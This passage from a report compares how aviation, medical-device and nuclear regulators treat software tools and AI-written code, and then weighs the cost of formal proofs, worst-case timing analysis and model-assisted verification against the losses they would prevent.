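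Clearance would also be weak evidence of the code's quality. According to Innolitics, the FDA sees the documents, the risk file and the test evidence, but never the code itself. The manufacturer has to ensure that these records describe the code accurately.

#### Cybersecurity law and the component list

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since 2023, applies to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Applicants must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after release, and must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. They must also supply updates and patches and provide a software bill of materials listing the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

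In February 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on meeting these duties. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the changes as minor. They mainly align the guidance with the FDA's new quality regulation, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA still expects threat modelling, access controls, extensive testing (including attempts to break in) and a way to install patches promptly. The guidance is not binding and does not require any particular technical measure, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out, but the duties in section 524B are law.

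ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate software they use in their quality system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. If a model produces official records such as trace links, a manufacturer may have to validate that use again when the model changes. The validation effort can be proportionate to the risk.

The component list is a good way to catch unfamiliar packages that an agent has added to the device, because they should appear on the list, where a reviewer can question them. But the list doesn't record who or what wrote the code, so it would not show which of the manufacturer's own functions came from a model. It could also miss a function that a model reproduced from an open-source library. If someone later found a flaw in that library, searching the list would not lead the manufacturer to the copy.

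### Nuclear plants

Nuclear standards already have rules for software tools. IEEE 7-4.3.2, which the NRC endorses, lets suppliers either test a tool enough to be confident that the features they need work properly, or use it in a way that lets later verification catch the defects it leaves. The second option resembles EASA's position on tools with fully verified outputs.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024) sets out joint principles from the American, British and Canadian regulators. Most of them concern AI that operates in a plant. However, the paper sorts uses of AI into four groups by autonomy and the significance of a failure, and one group includes systems that help people design safety systems. People have time to verify the AI's output before they act on it, but a hidden error could seriously affect safety, so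 the regulators call for a "robust verification process" for any output.

A language model that writes reactor protection code would fit this group. The regulators also suggest asking whether a tool could introduce a fault, whether it could miss one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. These questions resemble those behind aviation's tool criteria. As a starting point, the regulators refer readers to the tool rules in IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2. The document is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and acceptance by one of the three regulators would not bind the others.

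The Southwest Research Institute examined for the NRC whether existing regulatory guides could accommodate AI. It found possible gaps in 71 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The institute considered the guides on developing, controlling and buying safety-related software adequate for AI, though they might need additions. This is mildly encouraging for generated code, but the analysis is mostly about AI systems in plants, which raise concerns about training data and unusual outputs that don't apply to conventional code.

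Many guides imply that a person will carry out a task, but most of the underlying regulations require only that the task be done. A supplier that wants models to do its checking might argue that a model could perform a review. The model would still have to meet the tool rules and the strict independence requirements of IEEE 1012.

The NRC's more recent work has not produced a rule on the subject. The agency's web page on AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the term that a September executive order prescribes in place of "artificial intelligence". It lists a 2025 strategic plan and a public workshop on 15 September 2026, which covered the agency's own uses of AI as well as technical and regulatory questions for the industry.

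#### The British reports

Adelard's report for ONR is also mainly about AI in operation, but it calls the possibility that generative AI will write and test software "of particular concern". Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. A plant operator could therefore buy a valve controller or sensor that contains generated code without having chosen to use a model.

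Britain requires a two-part justification for computer-based systems important to nuclear safety. The first part, production excellence, shows that the supplier followed good practice from the specification to the finished system. The second consists of independent confidence-building measures, in which others assess the product thoroughly. Adelard explains that both parts are difficult for a trained model because good practice is still changing and nobody can test every input.

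Code that a model writes should be easier to justify, because independent assessors can still read, analyse and test it in the usual ways. The weak point is production excellence, because a supplier that cannot explain how it specified and checked its generated code would struggle to show good practice. If the component was bought, the operator may also lack the source code, which would limit how far the assessors could compensate.

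A companion report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), grades risk by autonomy, the effect of a failure and how easily people or monitors would detect the failure. It applies this scheme only to AI in plant control systems. Adelard does not consider current AI standards mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing such systems, and recommends establishing principles that would also cover AI used to produce safety evidence.

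ONR has tested its approach to AI with industry, but not on code generation. The Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation* describes a project on computer vision and data classification that ran from September 2025 to March 2026. ONR (2026) published the findings in May and stressed that they were not a formal regulatory position. They are not evidence that ONR would accept or reject model-written protection software.

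### Cybersecurity rules for aircraft and plants

Aircraft makers have to consider deliberate attacks as well as accidental faults. EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes require protection against unauthorised electronic interference that could affect safety. For years the FAA imposed similar conditions on individual aircraft designs, and in 2024 it proposed a general rule. An industry standard, called DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe, describes how to identify threats, assess their effect on safety and show that the protections work.

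The European Union also regulates how companies manage their own security. Since October 2025, its Part-IS rules have required organisations that design and build aircraft to manage information-security risks that could affect aviation safety. These rules could matter more for a coding agent than the rules on the finished aircraft, because an agent that reads outside documents and can edit flight software is a possible route for attackers into the product. A company would struggle to justify a risk assessment that ignored such an agent.

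The NRC's 2009 rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires operators of American nuclear plants to defend against cyberattacks on computers and networks that perform safety, security and emergency functions. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.152 covers the environment in which suppliers develop safety systems, and calls for controls that keep unwanted, unneeded and undocumented functions out of the software. The guidance predates coding models, but it applies directly to the unrequested functions they tend to add, even harmless ones.

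Little of the nuclear regulators' AI work deals with attacks on the development process. Lee and White exclude AI techniques for breaking into nuclear facilities, though they warn that attackers could manipulate a model through its training data. The NRC gap analysis recommends thorough cybersecurity testing of AI systems in plants, whether or not they perform a safety function. A supplier that uses a coding agent therefore has to apply the general security rules to it with little specific guidance.

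### A standard for AI tools and credit for proofs

The draft standard ISO/IEC 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, may give more specific advice. According to ELISA, it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Functional safety standards apply across many industries, so suppliers of industrial controllers could use the appendix without waiting for their own sector's rules. The text can still change before publication, and aviation, medical and nuclear regulators would each have to decide whether to accept it.

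In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant use formal verification in place of some reviews and tests. For instance, a proof that a function meets its low-level requirements for all inputs can replace many of the tests of that function. Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests for A380 software before DO-333 existed.

To get this credit, the applicant needs a specification with a precise mathematical meaning and a sound method, that is, one that never reports a property as proved when it could be false. The applicant must also justify every assumption and, if the proof is about source code, show that the compiled program keeps the proved properties.

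A team that uses proofs must still run tests on the real hardware. Where proofs replace tests, the usual coverage measurements no longer apply in the same way. The team must instead show that it has proved every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete and that the program contains no unintended code.

The language model that writes a proof should not need qualification, because the proof checker verifies its output. The checker would normally need qualification, since it could accept a false proof. TQL-5 could be enough if the checker only automates the checking of proofs. If the team also uses the results to drop other work, the checker could need TQL-4 for Level A and B software. Both levels are much less demanding than TQL-1, which makes proof one of the most promising ways to use a model without reading everything it writes. People would still have to review the specification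 independently.

The medical and nuclear rules described above have no equivalent list of what a proof can replace. In Britain, formal analysis can count towards the independent assessment of reactor software, as it did for the protection system at the Sizewell B plant. An FDA applicant could include a proof in a safety assurance case, but would have to argue for its value in each application.

### How the three sectors differ

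The sectors' rules differ more in how they treat the tool than in how they treat the finished code.

| | Aviation | Medical devices | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for a coding tool | Five qualification levels, or full verification of the output | Control of tools and settings for classes B and C | Validation of the tool, or verification that catches its defects |
| Most direct official comment on AI tools | EASA's September 2026 conference paper | None found from the FDA | The 2024 joint principles, on AI that helps design safety systems |
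| Main cybersecurity duty | Protection of the aircraft and, in Europe, of the companies that design it | Section 524B, including patches and a component list | Protection of plant systems and control of the development environment |
| Credit for proofs | Defined in DO-333 | Argued case by case | Argued case by case |

Suppose a company uses the same model to write a function that rejects bad sensor readings for a flight computer, an infusion pump and a reactor protection system. The aviation team would describe its development tools in the plans it submits at the start, so the regulator could object before the team had generated much code. The pump team would have more freedom to choose its methods, but might not learn of an objection until the FDA reviewed its submission. A late objection is a commercial risk as well as a safety risk, so the manufacturer has a reason to ask the FDA early.

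A nuclear plant may rely on two different programs to protect against a shared fault. Regulators value this diversity because separate teams are less likely to make the same mistake. If both teams used the same model, the two programs could look different but contain the same omission, and the supplier would need to show why this had not happened.

Section 524B obliges a pump maker to patch serious vulnerabilities quickly, and a model could help it write the patch in time. Aircraft and reactor software usually changes more slowly, and the team has to work out how each change affects the existing evidence. In all three sectors, making a small edit is easier to justify than regenerating the whole function, because the team can keep more of its earlier tests and reviews.

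## How the gain in assurance is weighed against its cost

A company has to meet the standard for its software's assurance level, but it can check more than the standard requires. For example, it could prove a function correct as well as test it, or add a second program that monitors the first. Language models have made some of these checks much cheaper, while others cost about as much as before.

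### Overhead during development and in the device

During development, a company pays for the use of the model, repeated attempts when the first code fails, and the computers that run solvers and proof checkers. It also pays experts to write specifications and review the results. These costs recur whenever the code changes, but they don't depend on how many devices the company sells. Engineers can usually wait overnight for a proof to finish.

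A running device has much less spare capacity. A bounds check uses a few instructions every time the program reaches it. A monitor, a small separate program that looks for dangerous outputs, needs processor time and memory. A duplicate channel needs a second computer with its own power supply and cooling, which adds weight. Aircraft computers may keep the same processor for decades, and the battery in a medical implant has to last for years, so designers must fit every check into the computing capacity and power that the control software leaves free.

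On the development side, verification can take far more expert time than computing time. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) checked two small modules from Scania trucks, one of which warns the driver when the steering fluid is low. An engineer spent about two weeks per module preparing for the checks, mostly writing specifications, although some of these came from earlier work. The steering module has 88 lines of C and needed 271 lines of specification. Its written requirements were so poor that the researchers had to consult the existing code to resolve ambiguities. Compiling the hand-written code and running a proof tool and two other checkers on a laptop took 41 seconds of processor time for the steering module and 87 seconds for the other.

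### Why a check that is cheap on average can miss a deadline

Control software usually runs in a fixed cycle. In Scania's trucks, a scheduler calls each module every 10 milliseconds, and a module that runs too long can delay others. Engineers therefore plan for the worst-case execution time, the longest the code can take on a particular processor for any permitted input and any state of the hardware.

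Suppose a flight control function has 2,000 microseconds in each cycle and never needs more than 1,600. An engineer adds a check that compares a sensor reading with a stored value, which takes 1 microsecond. In one cycle in 10,000 the two disagree, and the program spends another 500 microseconds searching a table for the cause. The check adds an average of only 1.05 microseconds per cycle, but in the worst case it adds 501, which brings the total to 2,101 and makes the function miss its deadline. The values are most likely to disagree when a sensor is failing, and a delay in the flight controls is more dangerous then.

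The developers of the seL4 microkernel had a similar problem. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes a scheduling method that saved work by leaving blocked tasks in a queue and removing them later. This was fast on average, but in the worst case the kernel had to remove nearly every task in the system from the queue at once. The first timing analysis, which also exposed other slow operations, gave worst-case delays of about one second. A new method kept the average speed and avoided the long delay, but proving it correct took nine person-months.

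Measurement alone can't establish the longest possible delay, because the tests may never trigger the slowest path. Analysing the machine code gives a safe upper limit, but only by assuming the worst wherever the processor's behaviour is uncertain. For seL4's system calls on an older ARM processor, the longest delay the team observed was 81 microseconds and the calculated limit was 436. A designer who relies on the calculated limit must therefore reserve more than five times the longest delay observed. The team also switched off branch prediction, which speeds up most programs by guessing which instructions come next, because a wrong guess takes longer than not guessing.

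Reserving this much time may require a faster processor that uses more power, which is a particular problem for implants. The analysis also applies only to the exact code the team examined, so if a model rewrites a function, the team has to repeat the analysis even if the new version passes every test and runs faster on average.

### Using a proof to leave out a check

A proof made during development can reduce the checking a device has to do while it runs. Suppose a pump's sensor gives whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The program divides each reading by 16, drops the remainder and uses the result to choose an entry in a table numbered 0 to 63. The largest reading gives 63, so a bounds check, which tests whether the chosen position is inside the table, would never fail. Once a proof tool has established this, engineers can compile the program without the check.

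Removing one check saves very little time, but a program that filters signals may look up thousands of values in each cycle. Removing the check also simplifies testing. No test can make it fail, so if the check stayed, the code that handles its failure would never run, and a team working to Level A would have to explain the gap in its coverage report.

The proof depends on the sensor's range. If a later version of the pump used a sensor that reports values up to 4,095, the position could be as high as 255, and nothing would stop the program from reading outside the table. A flipped bit in memory could have the same effect. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep checks where data arrive from hardware or unproved code, and to remove them only where the proof covers everything that could affect the value.

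Verified software is sometimes slower than ordinary software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the economics of proof, gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Programs compiled with it can run more slowly because it omits some aggressive optimisations that other compilers use but nobody has proved correct. At Amazon Web Services, by contrast, proofs gave engineers the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky.

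### What the seL4 proof cost

The original seL4 proof has about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of code. It took 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of C. The ratio isn't unusual. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that CertiKOS, another verified operating system, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code.

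Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates the total effort at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming. Much of that went into new research and tools, and the group thinks it could repeat the work in less than 10. For comparison, it cites a rule of thumb that certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, costs $1,000 per line of code. By that rule, conventional certification of seL4 would cost about $8.7 million and, in the group's view, give less assurance.

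Klein, Andronick and colleagues similarly conclude in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the proof cost less than full high-assurance certification but about five times as much as good ordinary engineering for embedded systems. The proof therefore looks expensive to a company that makes kitchen appliances but fairly cheap to one that already pays for the highest level of certification. However, the people who did the proof made these comparisons, which concern security certification. An aircraft maker would still have to pay for the other work that DO-178C requires.

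The effort of verifying a program may grow faster than its size. Klein and colleagues found that the length of seL4's specifications grew in proportion to the code, the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved, and effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof. This suggests that ten times as much code would need a hundred times the effort. The essay on cyber resilience uses this relationship to estimate that verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years, even if AI made the work ten times faster.

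This is a rough guide at best. The three measurements covered different parts of the project. In a wider study, the square relationship fitted only about 50 of some 200 collections of proofs, although software proofs were prominent among the collections it fitted.

Engineers can avoid some of this growth by isolating the critical code. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, used the seL4 kernel in test flights to separate its critical software from less trusted parts, including a Linux system. Security testers with full control of Linux could not break out and disturb the rest of the helicopter's software. This shows how a proof about a small kernel can reduce the need for proofs about everything else, although, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the system is secure.

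Later changes require more proof work. The seL4 proofs have grown to more than 600,000 lines as the team has proved more properties and supported new features and processors. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, describes maintenance as one of the biggest burdens of formal proof, because even a small change to a data type can affect many proofs. Coding agents are especially useful here because they can make the related edits across several files.

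### What models have changed

The computing now costs very little for small functions with a finished specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested models on 423 tasks from the vericoding benchmark, in which a model writes the code and a proof in Lean. The models could search Lean's mathematical library, submit an attempt and use the error messages to revise it. Each request to a model counted as one call.

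| Calls allowed per task | GPT-5.4: tasks solved | GPT-5.4: average tokens per task | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks solved | GPT-5.4-mini: average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.3% | 26,000 | 36.6% | 27,000 |
| 20 | 79.7% | 41,000 | 44.0% | 51,000 |
| 30 | 89.6% | 48,000 | 48.7% | 72,000 |
| 40 | 92.9% | 51,000 | 54.1% | 91,000 |
| 50 | 95.0% | 52,000 | 57.0% | 105,000 |

With a limit of 10 calls, GPT-5.4 cost about $65 to run on all 423 tasks, or roughly 26 cents per solved task. The actual bill would be somewhat higher, because Yao assumed that rereading earlier parts of the conversation was free. With a limit of 50 calls, the smaller model used twice as many tokens per task as GPT-5.4 and solved far fewer tasks, so a lower price per token does not necessarily make a model cheaper.

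Proofs about a complete operating system kernel are harder. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to suggest one step of a proof at a time. Conventional tools repaired faulty steps, discarded dead ends and tried to finish any proof that the search could not. The better version proved 77.6% of the test theorems about the seL4 kernel, but these tended to have short proofs and accounted for only 36.2% of the lines in the human-written proofs.

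Effort on seL4 grew in proportion to proof length, so 36.2% is probably closer to the share of labour the system could have saved. He and his colleagues also report a saving of 79.8% when people and the system work together. They simulated this collaboration by giving the system the opening lines of existing proofs, and counted every theorem equally, however long its proof.

Successful proofs took 139 minutes on average, although 58% took less than 10. Running the search with general-purpose models through a paid service cost about $4.10 per theorem. At that price, attempting all 29,125 theorems in the dataset would cost about $120,000, much less than 20 person-years of expert work. However, the best version using a general-purpose model proved only 52% of a sample of 200 theorems. Experts would also have to write the specifications and choose the intermediate theorems to prove, both of which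 the dataset already supplied.

Reports from individual projects suggest larger savings. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify security software in SPARK, including encryption and secure network connections. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions, and Philipp puts the cost of supervising the agents at between one-fortieth and one-twentieth of the cost of comparable verification by hand. The agents proved that selected parts of the software met their specifications, but for the rest they proved only the absence of run-time errors. The proof tool missed some defects, so the project also needed tests with known answers, trials with other software and human review.

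In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. People guided the model but wrote none of the proof. The model had a template, a closely related proof that had taken experts several months. A project without one might save less time. The proofs about 123 libraries took only a few weeks, according to Anthropic, but the team could base many of the specifications on existing tests.

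As proofs take less effort to produce, review makes up a larger share of the total effort. In *APAS-VERUS*, Milnes (2026) used models to write and verify all 121 variants of the algorithms in a textbook, 81 of them parallel, and found that reviewing the code and proofs had become the bottleneck.

### Where more computing stops helping

Extra attempts may achieve little if a model is too weak for the task. On the 62 hardest tasks in Yao's test, raising GPT-5.4-mini's limit from 10 calls to 50 increased its token use fivefold but its success rate only from 13% to 18%.

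It can be hard to tell when a model has reached its limit. GPT-5.4 had solved 32% of the same tasks after 20 calls, and a team might reasonably have stopped there. After 30 calls it had solved 68%. Yao suggests that the model's early attempts may have committed it to an unproductive approach. To avoid this, Yao had one copy of the model direct others that tried different approaches. The best version of this system solved 88.2% of all the tasks in 50 calls, compared with 95.0% for a single agent that kept working.

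For seL4, He and colleagues limited each theorem to 120 minutes because more time brought no noticeable improvement. Their successful proofs took 139 minutes on average, which is hard to reconcile with that limit, so the point at which more time stops helping is uncertain. The system proved only about 20% of theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. Most failed searches got more than ten steps into a proof before running out of attempts, and about 61% of the errors came from citing facts, methods or constants that did not exist. Helping the model find the right facts may therefore work better than giving it more attempts. Ahn and colleagues similarly argue that repeated sampling works when a proof needs little context but works poorly in large projects, where proofs depend on one another across many files.

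The way a model writes code can also make a proof take longer. The proof tool verified Scania's hand-written steering module in eight seconds. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o wrote versions of the module, the tool reached its ten-minute limit without verifying any of them. The tool had only two seconds to prove each condition, so the generated code may still have been correct, but an unfinished proof gives no assurance. Simpler code might help the tool finish more than a faster computer would.

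### Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of faults

The assurance level sets a minimum that a company cannot trade away. Beyond this, the usual argument compares the price of another check with the losses it would prevent. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that most software has gone without proofs because the expected cost of its bugs was lower than the expected cost of removing them that way. An expected cost is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. By this reasoning, an extra check is worth buying if:

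cost of the check < (chance of loss without it − chance of loss with it) × size of the loss

Kleppmann predicts that models will make proofs cheap enough to be worth their cost for much more software. The loss from a bug should include harm to everyone, but that harm often falls on users instead of the developer. A pump maker that counted only its own repairs and lost sales would therefore spend too little on checking, which is one argument for legal minimums. Open-source maintainers have a related problem, because they would pay for a proof that benefits everyone who uses the code.

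The table shows the comparison for two functions: a display that tells ground crew how long an aircraft component has been running, and the function that shuts down, or trips, a reactor. All the figures are invented. The probabilities cover the whole service life, and the costs are for a proof beyond what the standards require.

| | Maintenance display | Reactor trip function |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fault causes the loss, without the proof | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
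| Chance with the proof | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Size of the loss | $100,000 | $50 billion |
| Expected loss avoided | $900 | $4.5 million |
| Cost of the proof | $50,000 | $2 million |

On these figures, the proof is worth its cost for the reactor but not for the display, even though a fault in the display is a hundred times more likely to cause a loss. EASA's advice to apply more rigour where the risk is higher leads to the same priority. The proof would be worth its cost for the display too if mechanics relied on the display to decide when to replace a critical part, because a wrong number could then contribute to a crash.

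### When nobody knows the probability

Critics can object that the probabilities in such a table are guesses. If the chance of a reactor disaster without the proof were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the same tenfold reduction would avoid an expected loss of only $45,000, and the proof would not seem worth its $2 million cost. The cost equals the expected loss avoided when the chance of disaster without the proof is about 1 in 22,000. An engineer would struggle to show whether the risk from a particular program is above or below that level.

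Testing can help engineers estimate the risk of a disaster. Suppose a reactor's trip function handles 30,000 realistic, independently chosen shutdown situations without a failure. If its true failure rate were one in 10,000, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing every trial, so engineers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. They might be able to run that many trials in a simulator. The risk of a disaster also depends on how often the reactor needs to shut down and whether a backup works.

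Flight controls would need more testing than is feasible. Safety assessments for large aircraft typically aim to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. Showing this by the same method would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test rig. A change to the code could invalidate the earlier hours. Klein and colleagues also point out that testing depends on test inputs being representative of real ones, which is difficult to ensure for operating systems.

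A proof doesn't supply the missing probability either. It can rule out a kind of fault if its assumptions hold, but someone still has to judge how likely an assumption or the specification is to be wrong. Past projects provide little guidance, especially for code from a model that is only a few months old. The tenfold reduction in the table is therefore as much a guess as the starting probabilities.

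DO-178C sets objectives according to the severity of a failure, so developers don't have to estimate the probability of a software fault. Developers and regulators can check whether the objectives have been met, but this doesn't show whether the money spent on one objective would prevent more harm if spent on something else.

A company can still use the comparison by trying a range of probabilities to see whether its decision changes. For the display, even a 1 in 10 chance of loss would justify spending only $9,000, so the $50,000 proof would still not be worth buying. The reactor decision depends much more on the probability. If models made the reactor proof 40 times cheaper, the top of Philipp's range, it would cost $50,000 and be worth buying at any starting probability above about 1 in 900,000, so the company would need a much less precise estimate. But Philipp's figure is for supervising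 proofs about different software, most of them limited to run-time errors, so the saving for a full reactor specification could be much smaller.

A team can also decide which checks to do first without estimating any probabilities. It could start with the properties that need the least specification, such as the absence of overflows. In the Scania study, specifying which outside functions a module could call took about one day of the two weeks, and writing detailed specifications of behaviour took most of the rest. A team with limited expert time could therefore reserve such specifications for functions whose wrong output could kill someone.
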